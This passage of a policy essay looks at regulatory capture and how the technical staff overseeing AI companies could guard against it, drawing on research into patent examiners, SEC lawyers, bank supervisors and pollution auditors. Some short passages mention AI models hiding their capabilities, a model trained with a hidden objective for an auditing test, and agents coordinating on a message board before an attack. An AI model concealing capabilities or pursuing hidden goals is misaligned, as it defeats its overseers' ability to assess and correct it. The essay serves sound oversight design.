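| Only the committee | Company secrets, and people who speak frankly | Nobody outside can tell if the committee ignores it |
| A second body too | The finding, if the committee would rather forget it | Managers and engineers write more cautiously |
| The public | Outsiders' ability to check the work and press for action | Secrets, possible help to attackers, and most of the remaining candor |

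Bank supervisors keep their findings confidential, partly because a public warning can start a run. The public therefore saw the findings on Silicon Valley Bank only after it failed, when the Federal Reserve released more than two dozen documents. Until then, no outsider could ask why the liquidity findings were still unresolved. The Pentagon's testing office, by contrast, reports to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense, so Congress gets an assessment even if the secretary ignores it.

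Making disagreements visible doesn't always discourage people from raising them. The Food and Drug Administration's survey results improved after it made differing opinions more visible, according to Harrison. The NRC publishes summaries of its decisions on differing professional opinions and may release the main records if the person who filed the opinion asks. Letting objectors choose seems sensible because their careers are at risk.

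For an AI company, memos should start out confidential. If the committee rejects a serious finding, or a repair is more than 30 days late, a copy should automatically go to a second body, such as the California attorney general for OpenAI or the Long-Term Benefit Trust for Anthropic. The engineers then wouldn't have to decide whether to bypass the committee. Managers would choose their words more carefully in a dispute, but they could keep the memo from going to the second body by fixing the problem on time.

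Once a year, the committee should publish how many findings it received, how many it rejected and how long the rest have been open. Such a report on Silicon Valley Bank would have shown 31 open findings, 15 of them more than a year old. Publishing those numbers might have frightened the bank's depositors, a risk that AI companies don't face because they have no depositors.

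## Keeping the staff from adopting the company's view

A rule that sends every serious finding to the committee is useless if the staff stop reporting serious findings. Engineers who work inside an AI company for years may come to share its ideas about which risks are normal, and their memos will then read like the company's own briefings. This is capture, in which overseers come to serve the interests or share the outlook of the people they oversee, and it can happen without bribery.

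An engineer may go easy on a company because they hope to work there or because they don't want to annoy the managers who supply the data. They may also come to like the company's researchers and feel like one of them. Or the engineer and the researchers may have trained in the same places and share assumptions that neither notices. These four causes need different remedies. A ban on taking a job at the company, for example, won't change what an engineer learned in graduate school.

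### The hope of a later job

The strongest evidence that job prospects can bias an official comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied more than a million patent applications. Many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file applications, so they often judge the work of a possible employer. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them, after allowing for differences between examiners and between firms. Their grant rates were also 6.2 to 11 percent higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer.

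The favoritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners, so admiration for the firms' work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Examiners who later left also favored firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the patent office didn't. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations, which suggests they were weaker. The office assigns applications within each specialty more or less at random, so examiners couldn't have picked the easy ones.

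The data can't show whether firms and officials made a deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that they don't need one, since officials can see whom firms have hired before and act accordingly. Protecting whistleblowers does little in that case, because there is no agreement to expose.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seem to behave differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent left for private law firms. In cases that brought damages, those who left had won larger sums than their colleagues.

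The toughest SEC lawyers were those who later joined firms that often defend clients against the agency. Compared with joining a typical firm, joining one at the 75th percentile for such work was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent increase in the likelihood of criminal proceedings, and a 7.4 percent increase in the likelihood of charges against the chief executive. A firm that defends companies presumably wants a lawyer who has proved hard to beat. However, some outcomes were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, near the agency's leaders, or joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study also couldn't include cases the SEC never brought, where a favor would be easiest to hide.

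Research on bank regulators also gives little support to the idea that they go easy on banks in return for jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used the online résumés of more than 35,000 current and former regulators. About 10 percent of them moved between regulatory agencies and industry, in either direction, each year (Cochrane 2014). More people both joined and left the agencies when enforcement was intense. If banks were rewarding leniency, they should have hired more people when enforcement was lax. The economists suggest that people gain knowledge at an agency that is worth more when the rules are strict. But they measured movements between jobs, so their data can't show how any one regulator treated a future employer.

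*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive, and *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that the revolving door's effects vary by agency. The type of work probably explains much of the difference. A patent examiner decides mostly alone and can give a firm exactly what it wants by granting a patent, whereas a trial lawyer shows skill by winning cases.

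Ambition may encourage an engineer who checks AI models to find hidden flaws, because doing so is an impressive skill that companies pay for. But the engineer also decides whether to follow up odd log entries, and a decision not to is more like a patent grant, because few people will ever know about it.

An overseer can't expect to detect this bias from its own records. Suppose an honest staff sides with the company in 70 percent of its memos and a biased one does so in 80 percent, a shift about as large as the patent examiners'. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing them would take about 290 memos from each, or 580 in all, which would take 29 years at 20 memos a year.

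### Dependence on the company for information

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in October 2011 to examine the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, including one held just after her colleagues had questioned Goldman about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander that bothered some of them. One examiner suggested telling Goldman not to take their questions as criticism, because the team didn't want to discourage it from disclosing such deals in future.

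The examiner had a sensible reason for being polite, but supervisors who follow that reasoning at every meeting will never criticize anything. The evidence is mostly individual cases, and no one has measured this effect as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for job prospects, so it is hard to say how common it is.

Outside assessors of AI models face a mild form of the same pressure. OpenAI reviewed METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) before publication and asked for one material change. METR had mentioned differences between the draft and published versions of an OpenAI paper when explaining how OpenAI had followed up one of METR's recommendations. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential, so METR removed the reference. METR said its conclusions hadn't changed, and the request may well have been reasonable, but readers lost a detail about how OpenAI had responded to advice.

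The remedy is to give the staff a right of access, as in the draft clause for boards, even if managers then volunteer less information. An engineer who can demand a log has less reason to worry about offending the person who holds it.

### Identity and social ties

The law professor James Kwak calls a less deliberate kind of influence "cultural capture". In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), he argues that regulators are more likely to adopt views from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. In 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer agency visited a large bank, an executive introduced himself to an employee of the bank's regulator, whom he mistook for one of the visitors. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

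Kwak draws partly on experiments. In one, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. That experiment didn't study regulators, and Kwak (2016) conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that the effect is very hard to prove in regulation because every decision has several possible causes.

Some of the best-known evidence comes from the New York Fed. In the late spring of 2009, its president, William Dudley, called David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to commission a study of systemic risk, according to Beim's testimony to a Senate committee (Beim, 2014). Beim interviewed dozens of employees. He found that examiners were too deferential to banks and afraid to contradict their bosses, who often weakened findings by pushing for consensus, according to a ProPublica report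 republished by Common Dreams (*Inside New York Fed*, 2014). One supervisor told the researchers, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the [regulatory] capture set in" (CU Times, *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis*, 2014).

Beim had unusually good access, but he studied one institution just after a crisis and had nothing to compare it with. His interviews also revealed as much fear of superiors as sympathy for banks. The fear of superiors fits later research on who makes the decision. *Subordinates in Charge* (Dessein, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) studied a reform that gave lower-level supervisors authority over some bank branches. Those branches became 57 to 80 percent more likely to face intervention.

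Segarra's case is more disputed. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed fired her in May 2012, after seven months. She said it fired her for following Beim's recommendations. The Fed categorically rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had fired her for poor performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. The recordings are good evidence of how these examiners talked to each other, but they don't establish why she lost her job or whether other teams behaved the same way.

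Veltrop and colleagues surveyed individual supervisors at the two Dutch financial regulators and ran an experiment there. They found that supervisors who identified with the financial sector were more lenient. Former industry employees were more likely to identify with it, but this effect was weaker among those who thought of themselves strongly as professional supervisors.

One set of survey results covers 254 supervisors, who were asked, for instance, how far they agreed that criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on identification with the sector guessed that their boss would rate their work about 0.2 standard deviations lower. That effect is small, and it appeared only after the researchers controlled for people's attachment to their agency and profession. The simple correlation was -0.05, which is close to zero. A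 guess about a boss's opinion is also a poor measure of leniency, so the experiment is the more useful half of this research.

### Shared training

An assumption is harder to notice when everyone in the room learned it at the same time. The best evidence I have comes from judges. The economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu studied a two-week economics course that about 40 percent of American federal judges had attended by 1990. After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions and ruled against regulatory agencies more often.

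The economists could compare the same judges before and after they attended, which rules out many other explanations. But the judges chose to go, and some may already have been changing their minds. The result also doesn't show that the new rulings were wrong. Good training should change people's decisions, so an overseer can't treat every belief its staff share with the company as a sign of capture.

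AI engineers learn from the same papers and often use the same tests. Suppose most of them assume that a model can't do a task if it has failed 50 times. Someone who has spent years breaking into computers may ask what happens on the 5,000th attempt, because an attacker would keep trying. A staff drawn entirely from AI companies could leave that question out of every report without meaning to help the company. More independence from managers wouldn't help, since the engineers would believe they had checked everything.

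### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test a different system in a two-year trial at 473 plants. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the regulator randomly assigned an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

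Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the independent engineers found that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants began to pollute less. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. Their skills and outlook can't have changed between one plant and the next, so the terms of the work must have caused the difference.

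This trial provides the strongest evidence for any of the safeguards, because the researchers assigned plants at random and had a second measurement to compare. But they introduced several changes together, so we can't tell from the trial how much random assignment would achieve without central pay or repeated measurements. Smoke can also be measured against a right answer, whereas two honest engineers can disagree for weeks about whether a model meant to deceive anyone.

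AI regulators could easily copy the payment system. Random assignment would be harder, because only a few organizations can examine the largest models, and some have staff who used to work for the company being assessed. Choosing randomly between two qualified assessors protects less than choosing among 40, but it would still prevent the company from picking the friendlier one.

### Alternating examiners and a second team

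State and federal regulators have both examined state-chartered American banks for decades, usually taking turns every 12 or 18 months. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi compared the ratings that each side gave the same banks and found that federal examiners downgraded them almost twice as often as state examiners. The schedule was fixed in advance, so a bank's condition didn't determine who examined it.

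States whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures. The economists found that state regulators gave more weight to the local economy and sometimes had fewer resources. They found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. A second team can therefore help an overseer see that the first is lenient, even if the reason is unknown. The arrangement has drawbacks, since both teams must learn the same bank, and state examiners partly reversed the federal downgrades when their turn came.

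A board could use a smaller version. Each year a second team could redo four of the staff's 20 memos, which the committee's secretary would draw at random. If the staff had softened five of the 20, the sample would have a 72 percent chance of including at least one of them. The second team would have to start from the raw logs, because a summary would omit whatever the memo had omitted. For a staff of 15, redoing a fifth of the work would take about three more people, who would all gain access to the company's secrets.

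The team also has to recognize when a memo is too soft on the company. If both teams came from the same company, they might miss the same things, so a university group or the staff of another overseer would be a better choice for some of the four.

### Rotation and distance

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, where they can enter the control room without an appointment. It has long limited each inspector's stay at one plant to seven years, partly to keep inspectors from growing too close to the plant's staff. The agency chose that number by judgment rather than by testing different limits. A limit makes recruitment harder, because inspectors and their families know they will have to move.

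Audits of factory working conditions provide some evidence that familiarity with a site affects what inspectors report. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analyzed almost 17,000 audits in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when somebody on the team had inspected the factory before. That may mean the auditors had grown lenient, or that the factory had fixed the earlier problems. Teams with less training also reported fewer violations, so replacing an experienced auditor with a new one can make inspections worse.

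If each member of a staff of 15 left after three years and each replacement took six months to learn the company's systems, the staff would have five newcomers a year and lose 2.5 person-years, or a sixth of its capacity. With seven-year terms the loss would be about 7 percent. Staggered terms of four or five years, with no more than a third of the team leaving in any year, seem a reasonable compromise. A regulator, unlike a board, can also move its engineers from one developer to another, which preserves much of what they know about AI.

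Bank examiners who work full time inside a large bank share its lifts and cafeteria with the people they examine. American regulators have moved some of them to offices elsewhere. This should weaken social ties, but distance can also lead banks to take more risk. Yadav Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela studied banks whose regulator closed the nearby field office. Compared with similar banks in the same area, those banks paid out more cash, borrowed more, and became more likely to fail. The closures increased the distance much more than a move across the street would, so the finding is a reason to avoid moving examiners too far from the bank.

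A board could give its technical staff a separate office and send them into the company two or three days a week. They can read logs from their own office, but they should sometimes eat lunch with the company's researchers, who might mention an odd result that they wouldn't put in a report. They shouldn't attend the company's product celebrations or accept its gifts.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars someone, for a fixed time after leaving a post, from working for an organization they oversaw or overseeing one they worked for. Some rules are much weaker. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, joined a law firm in 2013, he couldn't represent the firm's clients before the agency for a year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out that he could still advise them behind the scenes.

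Government employees care about such rules. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao studied a restriction that applies to American officials once their base pay passes a certain level. In agencies with broad powers over high-paying industries, they estimated that 32 percent of regulators gave up about 5 percent of their possible pay to stay below that level. The restriction therefore also discouraged people from taking more senior jobs. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their own results don't by themselves justify a cooling-off period, because it could deter talented recruits or remove a reason to work hard.

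A delay also gives confidential knowledge time to go out of date. In 2014 a former New York Fed examiner who had joined Goldman obtained confidential documents from a former colleague at the Fed. Goldman later paid New York State a $50 million penalty. Six months may be enough for the details of a particular AI model to become outdated, but an engineer who knows how the staff choose their tests could help a company prepare for them for years afterward.

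California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job, so a clause barring an engineer from joining the company would probably fail there. The board could instead make it company policy not to hire its overseers' engineers for a year after they leave, though a lawyer should check the wording. The policy wouldn't stop a competitor from hiring them. Paying five departing engineers a year their full $900,000 salaries to take 12 months off would cost the overseer $4.5 million, almost 9 percent of the $52.5 million budget assumed earlier.

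Engineers who begin discussing a job with the company should tell the overseer immediately and stop working on the company's models that day. Company managers who approach an engineer about a job should have to report it too, so that the overseer doesn't depend on the engineer's honesty alone.

### Mixed backgrounds

Recruiting from outside the industry reduces the habits that staff share with the companies, but the evidence that former industry employees are more lenient is mixed. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2022) found that banks held less regulatory capital and grew faster when former finance professionals sat on the boards of banking authorities. This suggests lenient supervision, but the finding is an association, and governments that already wanted easier rules may have appointed such people. In a smaller sample of 195 pairings of lawyers with cases, deHaan and colleagues found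 no systematic difference in results between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and other SEC lawyers.

An AI overseer needs staff with industry experience, because few people outside the industry have trained a large model. It could limit recruits from the company it oversees to perhaps a third of the staff, and fill the other posts with security engineers, statisticians and people from aviation or medicine. The people in these other posts would need several months to learn how models work, and would ask many basic questions in that time, a few of which the experts would find surprisingly hard to answer.

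The Dutch results suggest a cheaper measure: giving engineers a professional identity separate from the company. A staff of 15 inside a company of several thousand has few peers. Regular meetings with the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and independent testers would let them take pride in good checking and compare methods without sharing the company's secrets. The meetings could also create a group outlook, but it wouldn't be the company's.

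### A small field

People who work on AI safety often move between companies and the bodies that check them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reported. The table includes some other moves.

| Person | Earlier post | Later post |
|---|---|---|
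| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Trustee, Long-Term Benefit Trust | Executive, Anthropic |
| Jasmine Wang | Team leader, UK AI Security Institute | Safety researcher, OpenAI |
| Mikita Balesni | Founding member, Apollo Research | Safety researcher, OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Irving | Researcher, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Chief scientist, UK AI Security Institute |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief technology officer, UK AI Security Institute |
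| Paul Christiano | Researcher, OpenAI; later the US government | Director, OpenAI's nonprofit, and member of its Safety and Security Committee |

None of these moves is evidence of bias. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026, including Wang and Balesni. In their letter afterwards, Korbak and colleagues urged the company to keep its promises to outside assessors. It would be hard to argue from that letter that moving to OpenAI had made them stop caring about outside checks.

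Cuéllar's move raises a narrower procedural question, because a trustee who is discussing an executive job is also helping to choose the directors who will supervise that job. Anthropic's trust could require a trustee to withdraw from its decisions when such talks begin, and could publish the date. A one-year gap before joining the company would be stricter, but it might deter good candidates from becoming trustees, since most have other careers.

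The checkers also have ties to one another. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and it now assesses OpenAI from inside while he sits on the committee that oversees safety there. He probably understands METR's work better than most directors would, but the committee could also ask someone without that connection to read its reports. The field is so small that a rule against every past connection would leave hardly anyone to hire, so overseers should publish people's connections and keep them out of decisions those connections affect.

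Outside assessors need similar rules. But an assessor that sends six people into a company for four months can't reasonably impose the two-year ban that applied to Microsoft's committee, and a nonprofit would struggle to pay for it. A six-month ban might be possible, with public notice of any job offer made during the assessment. Assessors could also copy the yearly audit of independence at Huawei's centre in Britain.

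### Hostility and factions

A staff can also err by treating everything the company does as suspicious. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let a panel of outside experts called Team B reassess the agency's evidence on Soviet forces. The organizers picked people who already took a darker view of the Soviet Union. Team B found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one secretly. It also expected the Soviets to have about 500 of a new bomber by 1984, around twice as many as they actually had.

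AI engineers can make the same mistake more easily, because models sometimes do hide what they can do. If the staff treat a bad result as proof that a model is dangerous and a good result as proof that it is deceiving the testers, the test has no purpose. The staff should write down beforehand which result would reassure them, so that a director can hold them to it.

Ambition may also make staff more hostile to the company, because an engineer who wants to be known for finding flaws has a reason to exaggerate small ones. SEC lawyers who later became defense lawyers were tougher than their colleagues, but deHaan and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra toughness was always deserved.

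Blind tests would catch both faults. The second team could give the staff ten models, some with a planted flaw and some without, and count the missed flaws and false alarms. Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025. Its researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three did. Every team had the same flawed model, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. Preparing ten models would cost more than preparing one, and the staff could still find the planted flaws but miss one that arose on its own.

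Strong opinions aren't a fault in themselves. Christiano joined OpenAI's committee while saying that the industry, OpenAI included, wasn't on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He also said outsiders should judge developers by behavior and results they can verify. A committee could judge its own engineers the same way.

Loyalty to one director is harder to measure. OpenAI's directors split with their chief executive in 2023, and in a similar dispute each side would want the engineers' support. Staff who sided with one faction would lose their access, or their jobs, if the other side won. The head of the staff should send every memo to all committee members at the same time. Private briefings are sometimes necessary, but the head should keep a list of them that every member can read. In government, the equivalent danger is an official who wants good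 news about an industry, or bad news about a company that has annoyed the president. A regulator could protect its engineers by publishing their conclusions on a fixed date that politicians don't control.

### Signs an overseer can count

An overseer can't see inside its engineers' heads, but it can keep a few records and read them once a year.

| Count | What might suggest capture | Another possible explanation |
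|---|---|---|
| Memos that disagree with the company | The number falls to almost none | The company has improved |
| Written dissents within the staff | Nobody files one for a year | The staff settle disputes in conversation |
| Serious problems that the staff found first | Nearly all come from the company or outsiders | The company's own teams are very good |
| Findings that became milder between draft and final memo | Most changes follow a meeting with managers | The managers supplied better evidence |
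| Refused requests for data | The staff stop appealing | The company stops refusing |
| Differences between the staff and the second team | The staff are nearly always the milder | The second team is too harsh |
| Leavers' next employers | Almost all join the company they oversaw | Few other employers need their skills |

Most of these checks can also reveal hostility toward the company if the overseer looks for the opposite pattern. A staff that disagrees with the company in every memo and is always harsher than the second team is probably biased too.

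The third count is the hardest to fake. When somebody discovers a serious fault, the committee should record who noticed it, when, and whether the staff had already seen the relevant log. One team at OpenAI saw the agents' message board in May, before the Hugging Face attack. If a committee's engineers had read the same messages and said nothing until July, the committee would want to know whether they had missed the danger or had come to regard such messages as normal.

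The committee should compare the jobs that departing staff take with the other jobs they could have taken. According to ProMarket, a publication on economics and politics, lawyers don't move between the SEC and the firms that sue companies for investors, although the work overlaps and can pay very well. It would be reassuring if people leaving an AI overseer went to a mixture of companies, universities, public institutes and critics of the industry. If five people left each year, the committee would need several years to see a pattern. It should also ask each of them on their last day which finding they had wanted to report but hadn't.
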